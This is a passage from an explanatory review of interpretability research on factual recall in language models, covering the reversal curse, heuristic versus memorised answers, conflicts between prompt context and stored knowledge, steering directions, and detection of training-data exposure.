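A model can also retrieve a true fact about the subject that doesn't help answer the question. *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma2-9B on questions such as whether Persephone would be a good consultant to a landscape architect. The model recalled that she was the Greek goddess of the underworld and answered no. It should have recalled that she was also the goddess of spring.

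They examined all 167 questions that the model got wrong in one dataset and attributed 74% of the errors to an irrelevant or incorrect fact about the subject. The right word was usually among the model's five most probable next tokens where it went wrong. According to their analysis, attention retrieves several candidates and a late MLP then ranks them, so most of these failures occur in the ranking. An earlier study of questions that combine two facts, *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), traced more than a third of reasoning errors to failed retrieval.

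Wang and colleagues then added a vector associated with the right fact to the hidden state at layer 37, and they report that this corrected 93% of the failures. This result is weaker evidence of storage than the swaps with fictional capitals. For Persephone, they chose vectors related to deities or nature, so the intervention supplied part of the answer. The right answer's top-five ranking is better evidence, since nothing was added, but "spring" might rank that high for many goddesses.

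Their other intervention avoids this problem. They fine-tuned only 32 attention heads and one MLP, about 0.3 billion of the model's 9 billion parameters. Accuracy on this dataset rose from 70.7% to 80.3%. Accuracy also rose by about 1.8 points on average on three datasets the model had not trained on, so it may have become slightly better at selecting facts in general.

### Reversed questions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the best-known recall failure, the "reversal curse", in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that each description fits only one person, and that the training text for a given celebrity always puts the name and the description in the same order. The models could not answer questions that reversed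 this order.

A fair test of reversed recall should use prompts with only one correct answer. The Space Needle is in Seattle, but "Seattle is home to" has many correct continuations. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names in a statement does not always produce a valid reversed question.

The failure has two possible explanations. The weights might link Daphne Barrington and the film in both directions, but the reversed question fails to trigger that link. Or they might hold only a link from her name to the film, as the one-way edits made with ROME suggest.

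Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, worked out what happens in a one-layer transformer. Leaving out a constant factor, its scores for the next token are

scores = M · (subject vector + relation vector)

where M is a matrix of weights. Each name has its own column in M for when it is the subject and its own row for when it is the answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry in Alice's column and Bob's row. "Bob's wife is" depends on the entry in Bob's column and Alice's row, which is a different number. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, training on the forward facts alone gives Alice exactly the same score as every other possible wife. In this model the reverse link is absent, so there is nothing for a better trigger to find.

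They also found that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data makes the reverse entries positive. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change the matrix that training produces. In a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, adding them raised success on reversed questions from near zero to about 50%. Because the remedy works during training, this improvement doesn't show that the reverse link was already there.

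In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact. But even when training fixes the problem, the model may be storing the fact twice. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that hide words and make the model restore them. With these methods, BERT-Large scored 86.4% on reversed questions about the invented celebrities, and Gemma 3 4B scored 45.0%. Both scores fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the name that answers the reversed question. The models' internal states for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably tell such a pair from other pairs of facts. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately, though they cannot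 rule out a non-linear connection.

Calderon and colleagues reach a different conclusion for large commercial models. They argue that the models know an association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts with direct questions and 74% with reversed ones, but in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models.

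Multiple-choice questions can't establish that a model stores a link in both directions, because the options put the missing name in the prompt. When "Oasis" is an option, the model needs only the forward link from Oasis to the Boardwalk to check whether it matches. Reasoning, which narrowed GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2, could also work with only forward links if the model lists some bands from Manchester and checks each one.

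The evidence therefore favours a one-way link for facts that appear in only one order in the training text. A fact that appears in both orders may well have two links, one weaker than the other, and a failure on the weaker one could be a failure to retrieve a stored link. Whether a fact counts as stored depends largely on how the fact is defined, because the weights can hold "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" without holding an entry that leads from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

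### Whether such facts deserve to be called stored

A sceptic could object that it is not useful to call a fact stored if no ordinary prompt can elicit it. A user who gets a wrong answer is not helped by the fact that a researcher could have obtained the right one by replacing a hidden state. If any intervention counts as evidence of storage, the claim that a fact is stored becomes trivial, because a sufficiently elaborate intervention could make a model output anything.

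Measuring what the intervention contributes avoids the triviality. Jang and colleagues added one fixed vector, built from prompts that did not mention capitals, to the state at the end of the list entry. Accuracy rose from 0% to 92.1%. Picking one capital out of their 2,000 candidates takes about 11 bits of information. Because the vector is the same for every country, it provides no information about which capital goes with which country, so that information must come from the weights. An intervention tailored to each answer would fail this test because it could supply that information itself.

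A model needs new training data or an outside source to state a fact it has never learned, but if it has already stored the fact, a different prompt, some reasoning, or training on other facts may be enough, as it was for the fictional capitals.

A model can store a fact without knowing it, and Calderon and colleagues say that a model "knows" a fact only if it can produce it reliably. An ordinary passage from Wikipedia is enough to bring out many of the facts they class as lost. The difficult cases are those that Gekhman and colleagues cite from earlier work, in which models seemed to encode an answer but failed to produce it even after large-scale repeated sampling. If no prompt elicits a fact, and no intervention does so without supplying part of the answer, there is little reason to say that the weights carry it.

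## When the prompt itself supplies the answer

The second premise is that nobody could work out the answer from the prompt alone. It holds for the fictional capitals, because an invented country's name gives no clue to its capital, but many ordinary prompts do contain clues. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model that continues with "Sweden" may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may be inferring the country from her Swedish-sounding name. The answer is correct in both cases, so selecting prompts by whether the model answered correctly, as most of the experiments described so far did, does not separate them.

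In the clerk's table, the landmark alone gave 0 bits of information about the city, but a person's name can give some information about their country of birth. Suppose four countries of birth are equally common, and each person's name makes one of them 70% likely and the other three 10% likely each. The name reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to about 1.36, so it provides about 0.64 bits. A model that always picked the most likely country given the name would be right for about 70% of people without storing any facts about them.

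### Four kinds of completion

Saynova and colleagues collected prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models in four groups:

- Exact fact recall: the model has memorised the fact, as when it completes "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with "Singapore".
- Heuristics recall: the model answers confidently from a surface cue, such as a name that sounds Korean.
- Guesswork: the model gives the right kind of answer without confidence, as when it completes "Joseph Clay was originally from" with "Ohio". The correct answer is Philadelphia.
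- Generic language modelling: the model continues with an ordinary word, such as "book" after "Walker added an immense amount of material to the".

They used three tests to tell these apart. The answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. It also has to recur when the prompt is reworded. An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's three top-ranked words for at least five versions of the prompt, and as a guess if it appears for only one.

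In the third test, Saynova and colleagues looked for surface cues. They checked whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name, and whether the model gives the same answer when asked where that name is common. They also replaced the subject with "he", "she" or "it" to see whether the rest of the prompt alone suggested the answer.

Because these checks miss some cues, the researchers also estimated what the model could have memorised. The recall group contains only correct answers about subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more than 1,000 views, and the guesses are about subjects below that threshold. For the heuristics group, they took names from an online generator, since a model can't have memorised facts about people who don't exist. GPT-2 XL predicts that the invented Serok Nuvrome is a citizen of Ukraine, apparently because of the name. It predicts that Balo Windhair is Canadian,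 an answer it also tends to give when the prompt contains only "he" or "she" instead of a name.

The recall group probably still contains some prompts that hint at their own answers. For example, it includes "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Japan". Shibuya-kei, a music style, has a recognisably Japanese name, but the check for names covers only people. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that they had no suitable filter for other subjects. The group is also less varied than its size suggests, because its 1,322 prompts for GPT-2 XL express only 191 different facts.

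### Tracing each group separately

Saynova and colleagues then ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, using 1,000 prompts from each group. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect for that prompt, so that prompts with high probabilities would not dominate the averages. They also used attention knockout to block attention from the last position to the subject.

| Group | Most important state in tracing | Drop in probability with the subject blocked |
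|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Last subject token, middle layers | 80% |
| Heuristics recall | No decisive state | Almost none |
| Guesswork | Last token, late layers | 40% |
| Generic language modelling | Last token, late layers | 7% |

Only exact recall clearly shows the early site that Meng and colleagues found. Results from the two Llama models supported the same conclusions. A small neural network given only the tracing results for three token positions identified a prompt's group 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the differences show up in individual prompts as well as in averages.

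In the heuristics group, the answer seems to come from MLPs at the last position. When the wording of the prompt suggested the answer, blocking the subject made that answer more probable. This makes sense, because the name Balo Windhair contributes nothing to "Canada". Blocking the name lowered the probability only slightly when the name itself suggested the answer. This is harder to explain, because information from the name must still reach the last position, perhaps through the tokens in between. Saynova and colleagues say that this result needs further analysis.

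### What a mixed average hides

The researchers also traced a mixture of 330 recall prompts, 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesses. The average again showed the early site, although about two thirds of the prompts came from groups that do not show it on their own.

For example, if restoring a state raises the answer's probability by 20 points on a third of the prompts and has no effect on the rest, the average gain is 6.7 points. A graph of the average would look the same if every prompt had gained 6.7 points. Dividing by the total effect makes the peak smaller, but it cannot show that the peak comes from a minority of the prompts.

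To find out whether this matters for earlier work, Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. They found possible surface cues in 510 of them, such as "MacApp, a product created by", whose answer is "Apple". Only about 478 had no detected cue and were about a subject popular enough that the model had probably memorised the fact. A few prompts were plainly defective, such as "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", for which "French" counts as the correct answer.

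Adding noise to the subject made the answer more probable for 22 prompts, 18 of which had wording that suggested the answer. For other prompts, the noise had little effect because the words next to the answer almost determine it, as "quantum" does for "physics".

The checks found an available cue in 510 cases (42%), but they don't show that the model relied on it. The model may also have memorised the fact. Saynova and colleagues do not claim to have proved that earlier results came from mixtures of prompts. If those results did, the effect at the early site was probably stronger for genuine recall than the published averages suggest, because the other prompts lowered those averages. The conclusion about the middle layers would still hold, but for a narrower set of prompts.

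### How training can encourage guessing

A model may have stored a fact and still answer with a common guess. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) found that fine-tuning on questions about little-known facts makes this more likely, even when all of those facts are true and appeared in the pretraining data.

They explain the effect with a one-layer transformer that receives a subject and a token for the type of question. If the model gives the subject an attention weight of a, the scores for the possible answers are

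scores = a · (scores from the subject) + (1 − a) · (scores from the question)

Suppose the model has a weak association between an obscure writer and "novelist", worth 2 points, while a question about occupations gives "actor" 3 points whoever the subject is. With a = 0.7, "novelist" wins by 1.4 to 0.9. With a = 0.4, "actor" wins by 1.8 to 0.8, although the association with "novelist" hasn't changed. This is another way for a model to store a fact but fail to retrieve it. For a famous writer whose association is worth 10 points, the model would still answer correctly at a = 0.4, by 4.0 to 1.8.

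Fine-tuning shifts attention towards whichever token better predicts the correct answer. For a little-known subject, that is often the token for the question type. But this token is the same for every subject, so training on one obscure actor's occupation also reduces attention to all other people's names in questions about occupations. Ghosal and colleagues prove this for the one-layer model.

They tested the idea by training real models on questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", the most common answers to three types of question. One training set covered more popular subjects and the other less popular ones, so the sets had the same answers but differed in how well the model knew the facts. The test questions all had other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the more popular subjects and 37.4% after training on the less popular ones. In Llama-7B, training on the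 less popular subjects also reduced attention to the subject, as the theory predicts.

Both versions did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, and the gap appeared among less popular ones. So to improve answers about obscure subjects, it can be better to train on famous ones. On history questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, Llama-7B scored 61.4% after training on the better-known half of the data and 58.8% after training on all of it.

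### Where a hint gets its meaning

A Swedish-sounding name doesn't break the second premise. A reader could use it to work out "Sweden", but only by knowing which names are common there, and the prompt doesn't include that information. A model that uses the hint has to get that knowledge from its weights.

In this case, the weights supply a rule about names, like the link from "van" to "Amsterdam" in one of GPT-2 XL's attention heads. Such weights don't carry a fact about Lindgren, even if they help produce the correct answer about her.

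People whose names are misleading provide a better test of recall. If someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Chile, a model that answers "Chile" must have something more specific than a rule linking names to countries. But testing only such cases leaves out most people, for whom the rule and the stored fact give the same answer.

A few prompts go beyond hinting and contain the answer. For example, GPT-2 XL outputs "Hell" as the place the invented Olre Hellspirit was originally from, and "Hell" is part of the name. The model still had to select those letters over everything else in the prompt, but it didn't need a stored link between this subject and the answer.

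### A false capital in the prompt

A prompt can also state the answer outright. An experimenter can test whether a model then uses the prompt or its memory by making the two disagree. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) began a prompt with a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for Poland's capital. "London" is the in-context answer and "Warsaw" the memorised one. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts.

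If the model answers "London", the first sentence of the prompt meets the definition of a carrier, because replacing "London" with "Madrid" in that sentence would change the answer to the same question. The weights still provide the ability to find and copy the city, but this ability is the same for every city. If the model answers "Warsaw", the link between the country and Warsaw must come from the weights, because the only capital named in the prompt is London.

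Yu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Pythia models, and counted how often each country and city appeared in Pythia's public training data. Models gave the memorised answer more often for frequently mentioned countries. They were also less likely to repeat a false capital from the prompt if that city appeared often in the training data. For example, they repeated Beijing less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, and this increase appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries.

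They then used direct logit attribution to find which of Pythia-1.4B's 384 attention heads influenced the choice, measuring how much each one raised the score of "Warsaw" compared with "London". They called a head a memory head if it consistently favoured the memorised answer, and an in-context head if it favoured the one in the prompt.

Multiplying the output of one memory head in layer 15 by −0.7 raised the share of in-context answers over the full set of prompts from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. The frequency of the country and the city no longer made much difference. Strengthening the same head raised memorised answers only to 50%, so it was much easier to make the model follow the prompt than to make it rely on its memory.

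A negative multiplier does more than turn this head off, because the head then lowers the score of whatever it normally promotes. This may simply reduce the score of "Warsaw" until "London" scores higher, without affecting how the model chooses between sources. The head therefore may not be a switch between memory and context.

The head is also specialised. Yu and colleagues decomposed its weights and found that it mainly promotes words related to geography. When they applied the same change to CounterFact prompts, which cover many other topics, the model gave fewer memorised and in-context answers and more invalid ones, which suggests that the head is not a general switch between memory and context.

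### The same conflict in 31 models

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They added five relations, including which sport an athlete plays and who wrote a book.

Across all 31 models, larger ones tended to give more memorised answers for every relation, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.81. Within some model families, the trend reversed for certain relations, such as company headquarters in Pythia.

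Some of this trend reflects which facts the models can recall. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly even without a false statement in the prompt. When these models repeat a false author, they have no memory of the correct one for the prompt to override. The conflict between prompt and memory is more genuine for capitals and official languages, which models of at least 1.4 billion parameters got right at least 85% of the time without a false statement.

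The effect of frequency was less consistent: it appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models but was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so they may have learned even rarely mentioned countries well enough for frequency not to matter. The frequency estimates may also not match Qwen3's training data, which isn't public, so the researchers had to use a general collection of text instead.

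Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect either. For capitals, it reduced the share of memorised answers by 10 percentage points on average in Qwen3, but the share was 41.4 points higher in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3 than in the base versions.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B preferred the memorised capital in 0% of cases when the prompt used the original question format, but in 95% when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The figure was 71% with "The capital of Poland is", even though this wording repeats the false sentence up to the city and might be expected to encourage copying. The effect of wording was much smaller in GPT-2, at 7 to 16 percentage points.

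As with the fictional capitals, a different wording shows that the weights held the answers all along. The words "Of course" act as a trigger in the sense that they help determine whether the model uses the link in its weights or the one in the prompt, even though they don't mention Warsaw.

Unrelated text can have a similar effect. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens on plant cell biology between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, the inserted text raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93%, but in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3 it lowered the share by 38.8 percentage points. By contrast, a passage that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models follow the prompt more often.

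A model can give the answer in its prompt without using the prompt as evidence. Rewording the prompt so that the capital was not London barely reduced how often Pythia-160M chose "London", so the model was probably just repeating a city from the text. The same change reduced Pythia-12B's preference for the city in the prompt by 42 points.

Fouilhé and colleagues also applied the logit lens after every layer to see which answer scored higher. In all the model families, the scores of the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. This fits Geva and colleagues' observation that models extract answers late. However, earlier states could already determine which source the model uses, in a form that the logit lens can't decode.

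They also cite a 2025 study in which heads that favoured memory and heads that favoured context could switch roles when the conflict changed slightly. Together with the effect of wording, this makes it unlikely that a model has a fixed preference for one source or that a single head controls the choice.

### Whether the model uses the directions that steer it

Researchers can often push a model towards answering from context or from memory by adding a vector to its hidden states. But the added vector might work by creating a state the model never produces on its own. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested whether the direction of such a vector also matters in the unedited model.

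Their prompts made a claim, true or false, with more or less authority. One false version said "The grass is definitely purple", and another mentioned an unverified rumour that the grass was purple. The model then had to name the colour of grass. They computed a direction as the difference between the average hidden states at the last position for high-authority and low-authority prompts. They used only prompts in which the claim was true, which prevented the direction from simply encoding a preference for false answers.

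Adding the resulting vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of answers that followed a low-authority claim from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it lowered the share for high-authority claims from 90% to 6%.

To test what the model normally uses, they exchanged values that occur naturally. If s is the direction, scaled to length one, and h is a hidden state, then z = s · h measures how far the state lies along that direction. They changed the state for a low-authority prompt to

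h′ = h_low + (z_high − z_low) s

This replaces the state's z with that of the matching high-authority prompt and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. They also made the reverse swap in the high-authority prompt and repeated both swaps at eight layers. If the model doesn't use the direction, swapping z should have little effect on its answers.

The exchange closed 68% of the gap between high and low authority in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Exchanges along random directions had almost no effect.

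These percentages add up the changes in both prompts, so a complete reversal would count as 200%. Suppose the model follows 90% of high-authority claims and 10% of low-authority ones, and the exchange moves these figures to 63% and 37%. The gap shrinks by about 68%, from 80 points to 26, but each rate has moved only about a third of the way to the other's starting value. The direction therefore accounts for about a third of authority's effect in Qwen and about 15% in OLMo.

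The evidence is also weaker outside Qwen. The effect was 2.9 times as large as that of the strongest control direction of one kind in Llama, and 2.2 times as large in OLMo. Compared with a stricter control, the effect was barely larger in Llama and only marginally different in OLMo.

In another experiment, adding a second direction to the exchange roughly doubled its effect on new questions about colours. As a control, the researchers shuffled the authority labels and refitted the directions 99 times. Each time, the exchange was at least as effective as with the real labels. The extra direction influenced the answer, but apparently not because it encoded authority.

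The direction also transferred poorly between topics. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed only 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned from materials. However, values taken from colour prompts closed 68% of the gap when the researchers inserted them along the materials direction. Average values worked about as well as those from individual prompts, so the values seem to carry a rough signal of high or low authority from one topic to another.

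A direction learned from questions about either countries or states distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in questions about the other, but exchanging values along it at any single layer barely changed the answers. This shows that information readable at a layer need not affect the choice of source there. However, single-layer exchanges were also weaker in the colour task, so exchanging values at several layers might have had more effect.

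### When the prompt and memory agree

In the conflict experiments, "London" indicates that the model used the prompt, and "Warsaw" indicates that it used its parameters. If the prompt instead says that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, both sources give the same answer, so the answer no longer shows which one the model used. This case is more common in practice, since people usually give models documents they believe to be true.

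The ordinary measures fail when the answer is in both the clerk's table and the prompt. Suppose someone asks where the Space Needle is and hands the clerk a note with "Seattle" written on it, which matches the table. Removing the note or the table alone loses 0 bits, because the clerk can still use the other. By this measure, neither contributed anything to an answer worth 2 bits.

The Shapley value avoids this result, but it gives the same figures for two sources that can replace each other as for two that need each other. Here, whichever source is added first contributes 2 bits and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 1 bit. The landmark and the table also received 1 bit each, although neither was any use without the other.

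An experimenter could change the note to "Paris" and see which city the clerk names. If the clerk says "Paris", the note can override the table. But this doesn't show that the clerk relied on the note when both sources said "Seattle". The clerk may check the table first and consult the note only if something seems wrong, or the contradiction itself may change what the clerk does. Language models are at least as hard to interpret, because their choices in a conflict depend so much on wording.

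### Detecting reliance on memory

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, developed a method for cases in which the output can't reveal the source. They focused on systems that retrieve a document and give it to a model as context. If the model already saw the document in training, it could produce matching text without using the copy in the prompt.

Their method runs the model with and without the passage and compares the hidden states at the last token. For each of a selected set of layers, it calculates

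shift = (state with passage − state without passage) · v

where v is the main direction in which the passage changes the states at that layer. A simple classifier then uses the shifts from 9 to 23 layers, together with some measures of the output, to predict whether the passage was in the training data. The idea is that a familiar passage should change the model's computation differently from a new one.

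They tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, each on 250 Wikipedia passages. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a passage from the training data a higher score than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The method's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95, while methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached at most 0.60. Leaving out the measures of the output made almost no difference.

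Several controls support the result. When Yu, Xing and colleagues shuffled the labels, the AUC fell to 0.5. Changing the prompt template had little effect. When they matched the two groups of passages more closely by topic, the AUC changed by less than 0.06 in the three models tested. The method also worked on a collection of books, with scores of 0.84 to 0.97.

However, the passages labelled as familiar came from before March 2017, and those labelled as new came from after February 2018. The classifier might detect this difference in date, for example from names and events that became common later. Matching the topics doesn't remove the difference. The labels are also doubtful, because models such as Llama 3.1, released in 2024, probably trained on many Wikipedia articles from 2018 onwards.

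On another dataset, MIMIR, the scores were no better than chance, between 0.48 and 0.55. The researchers attribute this to differences in where the familiar and new passages came from, but such differences would normally make the two groups easier to tell apart. The result would make more sense if the method mainly detects some cue other than exposure in training, and MIMIR lacks that cue.

Even with perfect labels, the method would detect whether a model has seen a passage before, not whether it uses memory to answer. A model can take an answer from the prompt even if it has seen the passage before, and it can recall related facts while processing a new passage. Yu, Xing and colleagues say that their method finds differences between groups of passages and cannot certify the source of any single answer. They suggest that future work should force models to use either the prompt or memory,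 which would provide labels for the source used.

### Two sources for one answer

A more direct way to find where a single answer came from is to block each possible source inside the model. If the prompt contains the statement that the Space Needle is in Seattle, followed by a question about its location, an experimenter could stop later tokens from attending to "Seattle" and see whether the answer changes. A separate run could disable the MLPs that enrich the subject's state. Either intervention alone might not change the answer, because the other source is still available, so a third run would have to combine them.

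It would be important to measure probabilities and not just whether the answer stays the same. Suppose memory adds 4 points to the score of "Seattle", the statement in the prompt adds 5, and 50 other cities stay at 0. With memory alone, the probability of "Seattle" is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 50) ≈ 52%

With the statement alone, the probability of "Seattle" is about 75%, and with both sources it is about 99%. "Seattle" is the top answer in all three cases, so someone who checked only the top answer would conclude that neither source mattered. The drop in probability shows that both contributed.

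If a model adds its evidence in this way, the answer may have no single source. The additive account of recall from Chughtai and colleagues makes this plausible, though they did not study prompts that state the answer. Alternatively, a model might copy the stated city without retrieving the stored one, in which case disabling the memory would not change the probability.

Neither outcome would affect whether the weights hold the fact. One can test that by deleting the statement from the prompt and asking again. If the model still answers "Seattle", its weights contain a link that is enough to produce the answer, whether or not the model used that link when the prompt contained the answer.
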